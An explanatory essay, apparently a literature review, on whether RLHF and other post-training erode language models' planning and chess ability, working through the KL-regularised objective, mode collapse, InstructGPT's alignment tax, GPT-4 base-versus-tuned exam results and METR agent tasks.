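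In one game from the follow-up, dated 19 November (Lichess, 2024), GPT-4o played White with both changes and beat gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. A single game is weak evidence of which model is stronger, but GPT-4o did much better than in the first comparison, and only the prompt had changed, not the weights. This is the strongest evidence from chess that a tuned model can have a skill that an ordinary prompt does not bring out.

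GPT-4o may still have lost some chess skill. It is a later model than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and its base model may have played far better than 1800. Measuring how much of the original skill the prompt recovered would require testing that base model, which OpenAI has not released.

Chess has remained difficult for many later chat models. *LLM Chess* (2025) found that many leading models struggled to finish games or win consistently against a weak opponent, though reasoning models did clearly better. *ChessBench* (2026) lists Claude.ai as its author, so its numbers need checking. It reports that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its rate of legal moves from 8% to 73%. If that is accurate, keeping track of the board was most of the difficulty but not all of it, because the model still failed 27% of the time when it only had to copy a move from the list.

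### Chess records in the training data

The open models most likely failed because they had seen much less chess. According to an appendix to OpenAI's December 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, quoted by Willison, GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and only games by players rated 1800 or higher. Mathieu Acher had left Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral out of *Debunking the Chessboard*, a series of tests of OpenAI's models, because he doubted that they had been trained on chess games.

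This also helps explain why the prompt's format matters so much. If a model learned chess from PGN records, a prompt that looks like a PGN record is most likely to draw out that ability. A conversation in which two people exchange moves contains the same information, but the model has probably seen far fewer of those.

Pretraining data alone can't explain why gpt-3.5-turbo played worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, unless the two had different base models. OpenAI could also have added chess data after pretraining. Slatton's thread mentions that someone had added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months earlier. A reader of Dynomight's blog thought that an OpenAI employee's chess data had probably been used in supervised fine-tuning for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. If only that model had the data, then gpt-3.5-turbo never had the full skill and so didn't lose it. This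 remains possible because OpenAI's statement about pretraining covers GPT-4 but not GPT-3.5. It's a poor explanation for GPT-4o, though, which played well after a change of prompt.

### Continuing the record instead of winning

A model trained to predict text produces a move that fits the game record, whether or not it is the best move. When the record looks like a game between strong players, the move that fits is usually also the best one, because strong players usually play good moves.

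Carlini shows that predicting a likely move can differ from choosing a good one. He gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a game that began with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The model brought out its own king in reply, one of the worst moves available. Carlini guesses that people who play the Bongcloud are seldom serious, so their opponents often copy it.

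He then ran a more careful test with puzzles. Different moves can lead to the same position, so he used a program to find legal but absurd move sequences that led to the puzzle positions. In one, a player gives away a queen while trying to turn a pawn into a knight. The model solved only about half as many puzzles with these sequences as with the real ones, though the positions were identical.

A made-up calculation shows how imitation could have this effect. Suppose that strong players find the right move 80% of the time and weak players 30%, and that the model weights each type of player by how likely the game record makes it. If the record suggests a 90% chance that the player is strong, the model finds the move with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. If an absurd record cuts that chance to 20%, the probability falls to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, even though the model's knowledge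 of chess is the same.

Carlini also considers whether absurd moves confuse the model's internal picture of the board, but his experiment can't distinguish this from imitation of weak players. In the game where a user gave away pieces, the model still made only legal moves, which suggests that strange play need not destroy its picture of the board. But if GPT-3.5's chess data had the same 1800 cutoff as GPT-4's, the model had fewer weak games to imitate, though its training data would have included some from elsewhere on the web. Counting illegal moves separately would help, because a confused model should make more of them after an absurd history, while one that imitates weak players should make legal but poor moves.

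The Alignment Forum study found a related effect in the chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, which predicted good moves markedly better in games between players rated at least 1800 than in games between players rated below 1400. The model may be imitating the players' skill level, but weak players also reach more unusual positions, which could explain the difference too.

In a full game, a base model's own blunders become part of the record it continues, so one early mistake may make it play worse than it can, and later mistakes can add to the effect. Full games against Stockfish can therefore underestimate a base model's skill, and single positions from well-played games are a fairer test.

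These experiments also make it hard to believe that OpenAI was secretly passing the moves to a chess engine, as one reader of Dynomight's blog suspected. An engine chooses its move from the position, regardless of how sensibly the players reached it, and would not answer the Bongcloud with another Bongcloud.

### Good moves without lookahead

Even if chat training had ruined a model's chess, that would count as damage to planning only if the chess involved planning. Carlini argues that even legal moves require thinking a move ahead, but a small model trained only on PGN records gives reason to doubt this. Prince, a blogger who worked on that model, reports that it relied heavily on the "+" sign, which marks a check (an attack on the king). When researchers removed the sign from positions where the king was in check, the model had nearly a 40% chance of predicting an illegal move. It could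 learn that certain moves follow a "+" without working out what the opponent could capture. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is much larger and may work differently, but its PGN prompts contained the same sign.

Carlini's puzzles are a harder test because the solution often takes several moves. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solved one rated 2600, in which the right move appears to lose the queen, but failed a trivial one that only required pushing a pawn. A player who calculates variations should rarely get the first right and the second wrong, but a player who recognises patterns could, depending on which patterns it has seen before.

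The scoring also allowed the model to solve a long puzzle one move at a time, with Carlini's program supplying the opponent's reply after each correct move. The model may have represented the later moves when it chose the first one, or it may have found each as it came. A test could distinguish these possibilities by using pairs of nearly identical positions in which the same tempting move wins in one and loses in the other because of a reply two or three moves later. A model that only recognises the pattern should play the tempting move in both.

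## How preference training reweights a model's answers

Without matched checkpoints, the block-stacking and chess scores can't show what RLHF did to OpenAI's models. RLHF's published objective gives some indication, because a short formula describes the model that would best satisfy it. We can use that formula to work out what preference training should do to a model that solves a planning problem often, rarely or almost never.

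### The objective and its best solution

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, write the goal of RLHF as maximising

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt and y is a complete answer. The model in training is π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The reward model's score for that answer is r(x, y), and E is the average over the training prompts and the answers the model samples. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from the start of RLHF.

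KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers the model now gives, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer. The positive number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to the reference, even when moving further away would earn more reward.

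For each prompt, the best solution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by an exponential factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims at the same solution. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

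The reference model, π_ref, is normally the supervised fine-tuned model, not the base model. The formula therefore describes only what RLHF adds, and any damage from supervised fine-tuning is already in π_ref.

### One planning problem, three outcomes

Suppose that every answer to a Blocksworld prompt is either a valid plan or an invalid one, and that all answers of the same kind get the same reward. If we divide the probability of a valid plan by that of an invalid one, Z(x) cancels:

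odds of a valid plan after training = odds before × exp(Δ/β).

Δ is the reward for a valid plan minus the reward for an invalid one, and a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). The table uses β = 0.1.

| Chance of a valid plan before | Reward advantage of valid plans (Δ) | Odds multiplied by | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | about 22,000 | 99.6% |
| One in a billion | 1 | about 22,000 | 0.002% |
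| 50% | −0.2 | 0.135 | 12% |

The first row shows sharpening. In the second row, training fails to create an ability. The improvement is proportionally as large, but a sample of 256 plans would still have less than a 1% chance of containing a valid one.

In the third row, raters slightly prefer a fluent invalid plan. RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which raters choose one answer over another with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in reward. With a difference of 0.2, raters choose the invalid plan only 55% of the time, but the model's chance of producing a valid plan still falls from 50% to 12%.

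A benchmark that takes one answer per problem would show this as a severe loss of planning ability, yet ten samples would still include at least one valid plan about 72% of the time. If β is instead 0.01, the same mild preference cuts the chance of a valid plan from 50% to about two in a billion, and no practical amount of sampling from that prompt would reveal that the model ever had the ability.

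Real rewards vary within each class, and that can reverse the result. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every valid plan earns 1 and invalid plans earn 0, except for one in a thousand that the reward model wrongly scores at 2. With β = 1, training raises the chance of a valid plan from 50% to 73%. With β = 0.1, training cuts it to 4%. Planning gets worse even though valid plans score higher on average, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the rare overrated plans.

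### The argument from zero probability

The formula only multiplies probabilities, so an answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that RLHF can amplify a model's reasoning but not extend it. The paper defines a model as having the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a nonzero probability.

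The argument is valid, but that definition makes it nearly trivial for real language models. A language model's last step is a softmax, which turns the network's scores into probabilities and gives every permitted token a positive one. Every finite answer therefore has a positive probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*. Even a network with random weights would count as able to solve every Blocksworld problem, although if it chose evenly among 50,000 tokens, it would write a given 60-token plan with a probability of about 10^−282. Under this definition, a model already has every ability before RLHF, which leaves none for RLHF to create or fail to create.

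Wu and colleagues prefer to count a question as accessible if the chance of a correct answer exceeds some small positive number. Under this definition, reweighting can make a question accessible. With β = 0.1 and a reward advantage of 1, a plan that appeared once in a million answers before training would appear in about 2% of them afterward.

The remaining limit is how far the rewards can raise an answer's probability. Raising a valid plan from a one-in-a-billion chance to an even chance requires Δ/β to be about 20.7. With β = 0.1, that is a reward advantage of about 2.1, which corresponds to raters choosing the valid plan 89% of the time. Raters who could recognise valid plans might well be that consistent, so the formula alone doesn't rule out even this improvement.

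Training would probably fail earlier, because reinforcement learning rewards only the answers the model produces. If one plan in a billion is valid, a million samples for that prompt would have about a 0.1% chance of including a valid one. DPO has a similar problem when its comparisons come from the reference model's answers, since raters can't prefer a plan that never appears. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target from reaching it. A bias towards fluent invalid plans is a fault in the target, whereas training that never samples a valid plan fails to reach the target.

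The objective also provides little incentive to find such a plan. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an identity in which a model's score falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its divergence from π*. In the table's second row, a model that never wrote a valid plan would score only about 0.000002 units of reward below the ideal model.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared RLHF training with a simpler procedure, in which the model gives N answers and the reward model picks the best. On reasoning benchmarks, training improved results much less than picking did. The reward model could evidently identify better answers that the model still didn't usually give after training. But Hou and colleagues had trained the reward model on correctness labels as well as preferences, so this isn't a pure test of preference training.

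DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, because its loss depends on how that answer's probability has changed relative to the rejected one's. Suppose both answers start at 10%, and training moves the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. The ratio has improved tenfold, but the preferred answer is half as likely as before, and 14.5 percentage points have gone to answers that nobody compared. Lv and colleagues report that DPO lowered the likelihood of both preferred and rejected answers, and suggest that this may harm reasoning and mathematics.

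Training can also do better than the formula predicts. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on three-block problems, where the model often samples valid plans, may improve its answers to a six-block problem for which it never sampled a valid plan. Shared weights can also do harm, for example if training the model to give short, confident answers to everyday questions leads it to answer puzzles the same way. Wu and colleagues' sampling study of training with checkable rewards found some problems that only the trained model solved, but more that only the original model solved.

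The limit on RLHF is therefore practical and depends on how often the model already produces valid plans, how strongly the rewards favour them, and how well training on one problem carries over to another.

### How comparisons can undervalue checking

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that even perfect comparisons can lead to the wrong behaviour, so a rater who always prefers the better answer may not remove the danger in the table's third row. They assume that pretraining has already given the model a set of strategies and that later training only determines which one it uses for each prompt.

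In their simplest example, the model has three strategies and must use the same one for three problems because it can't tell the problems apart. The numbers below fit that example, and the strategies are named to apply it to planning.

| Strategy | Value on problem 1 | Value on problem 2 | Value on problem 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the plan directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
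| Use a trick that suits problem 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Check each step and backtrack | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Checking makes every answer longer, which lowers the value slightly, but it always works and has the highest total value. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives two points for first place on a problem, one for second and none for last. Direct writing wins under this rule because it comes first on two problems, and the count doesn't reflect how completely it fails on the third. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count.

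A comparison records which answer is better but not by how much. Noisy raters can partly make up for this missing information. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model, they will split almost evenly on problems 1 and 2, where the difference is 0.1, and favour checking more clearly on problem 3, where it is 0.9. Over the three problems, they will prefer checking to direct writing in about 55% of comparisons, whereas perfectly consistent raters would prefer it in only a third.

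Zhao and colleagues question how reliably real disagreement among raters indicates the strength of their preferences. They also prove that the problem extends beyond RLHF. For any pretrained model and any method that learns only from noiseless comparisons, there is some goal on which the trained model falls far short of the best available result, even with unlimited data. The possible shortfall grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst-case theorem, so it doesn't show that planning is one of the bad cases.

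One experiment used 50 maths and reasoning questions, each with two correct answers, one that backtracked and one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a language model standing in for a human rater, chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, both with standard rating instructions and when simply asked to pick the better answer.

The result is suggestive, but people might judge differently, and preferring the shorter of two correct answers is reasonable. Training on that preference does harm only if the model then checks less on problems where checking would have changed the result, and the experiment didn't test this by training a model. A model that could tell when checking was necessary would avoid the problem. Zhao and colleagues think models find this difficult to tell, because most of the backtracking they examined in DeepSeek R1 served no purpose.

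Developers could reduce the bias while keeping human raters by asking them to reward checking, or to call a tie unless one answer is much better. Zhao and colleagues prefer adding a small number of scores that record how good an answer is or how strong a preference is. Such scores would show that direct writing earns nothing on problem 3.

### How the range of answers narrows

Without the KL penalty, the best solution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers where raters prefer the first to the second 51% to 49%. A model that only maximised reward would always give the first.

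The penalty weakens this effect but doesn't necessarily prevent it. If the two answers start out equally likely, the formula gives the first a 60% share with β = 0.1 and a 98% share with β = 0.01. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, a narrow range of answers maximizes the objective. A better training algorithm would only reach that range more reliably.

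Equal rewards don't restore variety either. If two valid plans earn the same reward and the reference model writes one of them 100 times as often, the ratio is still 100 to 1 after ideal training. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of good but unlikely answers so that the target distribution includes them.

Another cause is the limit on what networks can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark answers right or wrong. The ideal model would then give no invalid answers and keep the valid ones in their original proportions. A real network may be unable to do this and have to either cover many valid plans with some errors or repeat a few plans that are nearly always valid, and a small β favours repetition.

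*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* finds that a stronger penalty preserves some variety when the base model is already capable, but may hinder learning when the base model is weak, because it ties the trained model to poor starting probabilities.

Narrowing matters for planning when it reduces the use of a strategy that a hard problem requires. Suppose that a model checks its steps in 20% of its answers and that raters prefer unchecked answers 55% of the time. After training with β = 0.1, the share of checked answers falls to about 3%. The chance that ten samples include at least one checked answer falls from 89% to 28%.

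Less variety can also be harmless. If a model stops giving invalid plans, its answers become more alike even if the valid plans stay equally common relative to one another. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) makes this distinction for reinforcement learning in general. A study that finds a loss of diversity therefore also needs to measure how varied the correct answers still are.

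### Why lower probability differs from forgetting

Under pure reweighting, an answer becomes rare because its reward is low compared with the alternatives. Two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probability, and anyone who knew the rewards could reverse the formula and recover the reference model's probabilities. Forgetting, by contrast, makes the network worse at working out which moves are legal or what follows from them, so a valid plan can become less likely even when its reward is no lower than an invalid plan's.

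Since a model writes one token at a time, a small change near the start can make a whole kind of answer rare. Suppose the reference model opens with a certain action half the time, and training reduces this to 1% without affecting any later choice. Plans that begin with that action become 50 times rarer, but if someone supplies the action, the trained model completes the plan as well as the reference model does.

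*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found this pattern in models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The task used arithmetic problems with several families of solutions. During training, likelihood dropped most at the first number of a solution, which determines its family. When the researchers inserted a short opening from a neglected family into the model's own failed attempts, the model then produced valid solutions 17.6% of the time. Shorter cues without any arithmetic recovered none.

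So the model could still carry out at least some of the solutions it no longer started. The 17.6% rate doesn't show that it kept all its former skill, and preference training may behave differently. But the experiment shows why failing to start a correct answer is poor evidence that a model can no longer finish one.

The KL penalty offers limited protection against forgetting. It averages over the answers that the trained model gives, so it rises very little when the model abandons an uncommon one. If the reference model writes a certain plan 1% of the time, dropping that plan altogether adds a penalty of about 0.001 units of reward with β = 0.1. The penalty also covers only the training prompts. If those include no chess records, nothing in the objective directly protects the model's ability to continue one, and the formula doesn't show how much the changes to the shared weights will damage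 that ability.

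## Reasoning measured before and after preference training

To measure how much RLHF damages abilities that its prompts don't cover, researchers have to test the same model before and after training. OpenAI tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 this way, and other researchers have tested open models. Most of the results date from 2022 to 2024 and describe models that developers have since replaced, but they are still relevant because the argument about RLHF and planning began with that generation of models. The tests covered exam questions, reading comprehension, maths problems, text prediction and, in one case, multi-step work on a computer, but none used Blocksworld.

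### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares a base model with its own tuned version, a comparison the chess argument lacked. Both answered the multiple-choice questions from 28 exams and exam sections, ranging from the American law school admission test to a sommelier's certificate. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned version 74.0%. The tuned version did better on 13 of the 28 and worse on 15.

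The prompt was fair to the base model because it looked like an answer key, with several solved questions and an explanation for each, so the model only had to continue the document. Both versions wrote an explanation before choosing a letter.

One of the larger drops was in AP Calculus BC, an American exam in university-level calculus for school pupils, where the score fell from 66.7% to 57.8%. The exam had only 45 questions, so this was a drop of four correct answers. It is weak evidence of a loss of mathematical reasoning, because the difference between the scores of two equally good models would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points if their mistakes were independent. OpenAI's percentages and question counts also give the number of correct answers on the other maths exams.

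| Exam | Questions | Base model correct | Tuned model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 58 | 53 | 50 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 23 | 27 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 30 | 26 |
| AP Statistics | 40 | 24 | 25 |
| AMC 10 | 25 | 7 | 6 |
| AMC 12 | 25 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 233 | 142 | 142 |

Over the six exams, the two versions tie exactly.

This makes a general loss of reasoning in GPT-4 unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about planning. An exam question usually takes a few steps, and a model can sometimes reach the right option by ruling out the others. A plan is a free response, and one illegal action invalidates the whole plan. OpenAI did not publish a comparison for the free-response questions, because its sampling method probably favoured the version that follows instructions.

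The tuning did make GPT-4's calibration worse. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it assigns a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, the base model was close to perfectly calibrated and the tuned version was far from it.

Calibration can get worse without any change in accuracy. Suppose the base model gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40%, and A is right in 60% of such cases. If tuning raises A to 95%, the model's first choice is still A and still right 60% of the time, but the model now gives A far too much probability. The chance that ten samples include B also falls from over 99% to about 40%. Scores on a benchmark that counts only the most probable answer would stay the same, but a planner that samples many candidate plans and checks them might do worse.

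### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

OpenAI had found clearer losses a year earlier. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company made InstructGPT from GPT-3, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the reinforcement learning. The resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD (questions about a passage), DROP (questions that also require arithmetic on facts in the passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a story) and French-to-English translation.

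The paper calls this an "alignment tax", meaning that training a model to behave as its users want reduces its abilities elsewhere. The training data may partly explain the loss. Of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for the reward model, 45.6% were requests to generate text, while only 2.6% were requests for answers based on a supplied passage. SQuAD and DROP test that second skill, so the training did little to preserve it.

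Their remedy was to mix ordinary pretraining text back into the reinforcement learning. The combined objective is

E[r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ · E[log π(z)].

The first part is the usual RLHF objective, with the supervised fine-tuned model, π_SFT, as the reference. The second part increases when the model assigns a higher probability to z, a passage of pretraining text. γ sets the weight of the second part, and γ = 0 gives plain PPO.

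The mixture reduced the drops in score on all the benchmarks. The model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but remained behind it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. In a separate experiment with different values of γ, one value reversed the drops on SQuAD and DROP with little loss of reward. Strengthening the KL penalty instead lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the two scores. The penalty applies only to the training prompts, while pretraining text includes kinds of text that InstructGPT's users never asked about.

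InstructGPT's lower scores may reflect how it writes answers rather than a loss of reading or arithmetic skill. These benchmarks compare the model's words with a short reference answer, so a model trained to reply in full sentences can lose marks even when its answer is correct. Training on pretraining text could restore the terse style, the underlying skill or both. To show a loss of skill on DROP, researchers would need to test the model with several prompts that ask for the expected format, including some with solved examples.

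Preference training can lower scores on tasks that its prompts rarely cover. Planning may be one of them, because Blocksworld plans and chess records are probably even rarer in customer requests than questions about a passage.

### Separating the stages

Comparing a base model with a finished chat model measures the combined effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained two base models on summarisation and instruction following. After each stage, they measured how well the models generalised to new kinds of input and how varied their answers were.

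Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning, and that its advantage grew as the test inputs became less like the training inputs. RLHF also made the answers much less varied by several measures. They describe this as a trade-off between generalisation and diversity.

The first finding counts against the idea that preference training leaves a model with rigid habits that fail on anything new. The second is a reason to expect lower pass@k on problems where the most common answer is wrong. But neither task required a valid sequence of actions, and both findings used the supervised fine-tuned model as the baseline. If supervised fine-tuning had already damaged an ability, the RLHF model could compare well with that baseline and still perform worse than the base model.

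"Less varied" can also refer to either the spread of a model's next-token probabilities or the variety of its complete answers. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the two and finds that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect them differently. The variety of complete answers matters more for planning. A model may split its probability between "First" and "To begin" and then write the same plan either way. Another may put nearly all its probability on one option at every token except an early one, which decides between two quite different plans.

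*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compares a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, with the same model after reinforcement learning with PPO. Both versions were tested on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take several steps. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% after PPO. When it had to answer directly, accuracy fell from 12.2% to 11.0%. On the 1,319 test problems, that is a gain of about 250 correct answers with written reasoning and a loss of about 16 without it. The loss could easily be chance.

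PPO evidently made the model's written solutions much more reliable but barely changed its ability to find an answer without writing anything down. We would expect the opposite if preference training eroded multi-step reasoning in general. But the rewards may be less accurate for plans, because a judge can follow a school maths solution fairly easily and is more likely to miss an illegal move in a long plan. Without pass@k for the earlier version, we also can't tell whether PPO sharpened an existing ability or created a new one.

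The same experiment suggests that RLHF may not be the only cause of poor calibration. On the direct answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was already 0.86 after supervised fine-tuning, and PPO raised it only to 0.88. Both versions were almost completely confident in answers that were wrong about nine times in ten. OpenAI published GPT-4's calibration only for the base model and the final model, so it may also have deteriorated before reinforcement learning began.

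Supervised fine-tuning can also change the effect of later training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on maths raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to the base model, but after supervised fine-tuning it raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. The experiment didn't use human preferences, but it shows that a drop in pass@k after a full training pipeline isn't necessarily caused by the last stage.

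### Worse prediction and more regular answers

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared the base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, two open model families, with versions tuned with RLHF. The tuned versions were worse at the base models' original task, predicting the next token in text that someone else had written. Benchmark averages would not show this loss.

The usual measure is perplexity, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The tuned versions had higher perplexity on every kind of text in the study, including web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and news stories published after the models were developed. Their perplexity was higher even on conversations with chat assistants, the kind of text most like their own training data.

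If tuning generally weakens a model's ability to continue text, it might also weaken its chess play, since the model has to continue a game record. But Li and colleagues did not test game records, and a rise in perplexity doesn't always change the model's first choice. If tuning lowers the probability of every correct token from 20% to 10%, perplexity doubles from 5 to 10, but the correct token may still be the most probable one each time.

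The researchers then trained each base model and its tuned version further on the texts they were testing. The tuned versions still predicted those texts less well than the base models did. This suggests that tuning had changed more than the final step from the network's internal scores to its output. They conclude only that recovering the lost skill is not trivial.

The tuned models predicted their own writing better than the base models predicted theirs. On text it had generated itself, a tuned model gave its most probable token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the base model.

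To look for structure in those answers, Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts from both the base and tuned versions. Tuned models usually give less varied answers, so the researchers adjusted the sampling settings until short word sequences varied about as much in both versions. Even so, the tuned model's answers shared long passages. On average, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in about 60 of its 100 answers, and about a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens.

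They next aligned the answers with MAFFT, a program biologists use for genetic sequences, and searched for "anchor spans", stretches of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same aligned position in at least a fifth of the answers. For a prompt about the main differences between Python and JavaScript, most of the tuned model's answers contained the same spans in the same order, with varying text in between. The base model's answers had no such shared sequence of spans.

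The paper interprets the spans as "implicit blueprints" that let the model think ahead. It argues that a model writing a long, coherent answer has to make its own future text predictable, whereas a model predicting arbitrary text has to remain uncertain about what comes next. Acting towards a goal would then make the model worse at prediction.

They also tested whether the network's internal activity contained information about later tokens. They trained a linear probe, a simple program for reading such information, on one of the last layers of Llama 2 7B. The probe identified tokens up to three places beyond the next one more accurately for the tuned model's own text than for the base model's.

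Here "planning" means representing future text internally, and the evidence for it is indirect. Repeated spans show that the answers follow a regular pattern, but not that the model chooses a later span before reaching it. A model could produce the same structure without planning if each stock phrase made a certain kind of paragraph likely and the end of that paragraph made the next stock phrase likely.

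The probe has a similar problem, because predictable text is easier to predict from almost anything. The researchers found that the base model's internal state predicted the tuned model's text better than the tuned model's state predicted the base model's text. They take this as a sign that the tuned model holds a subset of the base model's information. If so, tuning narrowed what the model writes but did not necessarily add foresight. To show planning, a study would have to change the model's representation of a later span and find that the model writes the earlier text differently.

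Predictability isn't enough for success either. A model that repeated one word forever could perfectly predict its own output. In Blocksworld, a fixed skeleton helps only if it allows the actions that a particular arrangement of blocks requires. A model that always opened with the same move would often fail.

The study does show that a model can get worse at predicting text without its long answers becoming less organised. The tuned models had worse perplexity scores than the base models, but their answers had more overall structure. These models had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so either that or preference training could have caused the differences.

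### GPT-4 on multi-step computer tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran the comparison closest to planning in the everyday sense. It gave 195 tasks to agents built on several versions of GPT-4, including the base model. Each agent was a language model inside a program that repeatedly let it reason or act, such as by running a command, and then returned the result. The tasks included building a small web server, repairing a faulty one, copying the behaviour of a simple online game and answering hard research questions.

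With the simplest agent program, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 percentage points, a 95% confidence interval) and the tuned version from June 2023 on 30% (±6). METR's improvements to the prompts, tools and sampling raised the tuned model's score only to 38% (±6), a gain that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's tuning had about as large an effect as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

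If RLHF had destroyed most of GPT-4's ability to work towards a goal over many steps, the tuned version should not have done six times as well as the untuned one. But for several reasons, the 25-point difference should not be treated as a measure of how much planning ability the tuning created.

The base model probably had more ability than its score indicates. METR included a demonstration of an agent at work in the base model's prompt, but spent only a day or two improving that prompt and thought better results were likely. An agent must also keep to the required format for a long time, and a base model may drift into writing some other kind of document. If it had a 95% chance of staying on track at each step, it would get through 30 steps only about 21% of the time, however well it could plan.

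The choice of tasks may also have favoured the tuned models. For some groups of tasks, METR first tried an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, another tuned model, and kept the group only if that agent had some success. Tasks that only the base model could do would have had little chance of being included. OpenAI's tuning may have included training on code or tool use as well as preferences, so the gain can't be credited to RLHF alone.

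An agent can also succeed with little foresight. In METR's tasks, the model saw the result of each action before choosing the next, so it could notice and fix errors, whereas a Blocksworld test requires the whole plan at once. The tuned GPT-4 may have been much better at following instructions and reacting to error messages without being any better at planning several steps ahead.

### Preference training after reasoning training

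Erosion is easier to test in newer reasoning models, because reinforcement learning on checkable answers has made them good at multi-step problems before preference training begins. The original GPT-3 had little planning ability in Blocksworld for preference training to erode.

NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) describes a Korean reasoning model trained with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, training to control the length of its reasoning, and RLHF. The company saw a slight decline in reasoning when RLHF followed the training on checkable answers. The paper gives no figures for the decline, so we know only that the developers noticed it and thought it worth fixing. It also cites a similar pattern in the technical report on Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba.

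In NAVER Cloud's RLHF, the reward model scored only the final response, so raters' dislike of backtracking could not have directly affected the reasoning before it. But the company also used a KL penalty to keep the model close to the supervised fine-tuned version, which came before the training on checkable answers. If it used the same reference when it ran the stages in sequence, the penalty would have pulled the model back towards its weaker reasoning, whatever the raters preferred. A run with the penalty tied to the checkpoint produced by the training on checkable answers would separate the penalty's effect from that of the raters' preferences.

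NAVER Cloud's solution was to run both kinds of reinforcement learning together, mixing preference examples and checkable problems in each batch, and it reports that this preserved the gains from both. InstructGPT used the same idea, but with pretraining text instead of checkable problems. Both methods keep training the model on a skill that the new training would otherwise neglect.

Safety training raises the same problem. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats it as learning a new task without forgetting old ones, and proposes orthogonal gradient projection to reduce the loss of earlier abilities. This type of method removes the part of each weight update that would interfere most with what the model learned earlier. Mixing in old data has a similar effect because any interference then raises the training loss.

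### Whether the losses are reversible

InstructGPT's pretraining mixture and NAVER Cloud's joint training prevent performance losses during tuning, but they don't show whether a model can recover performance it has already lost. A new prompt recovered some of GPT-4o's lost chess performance.

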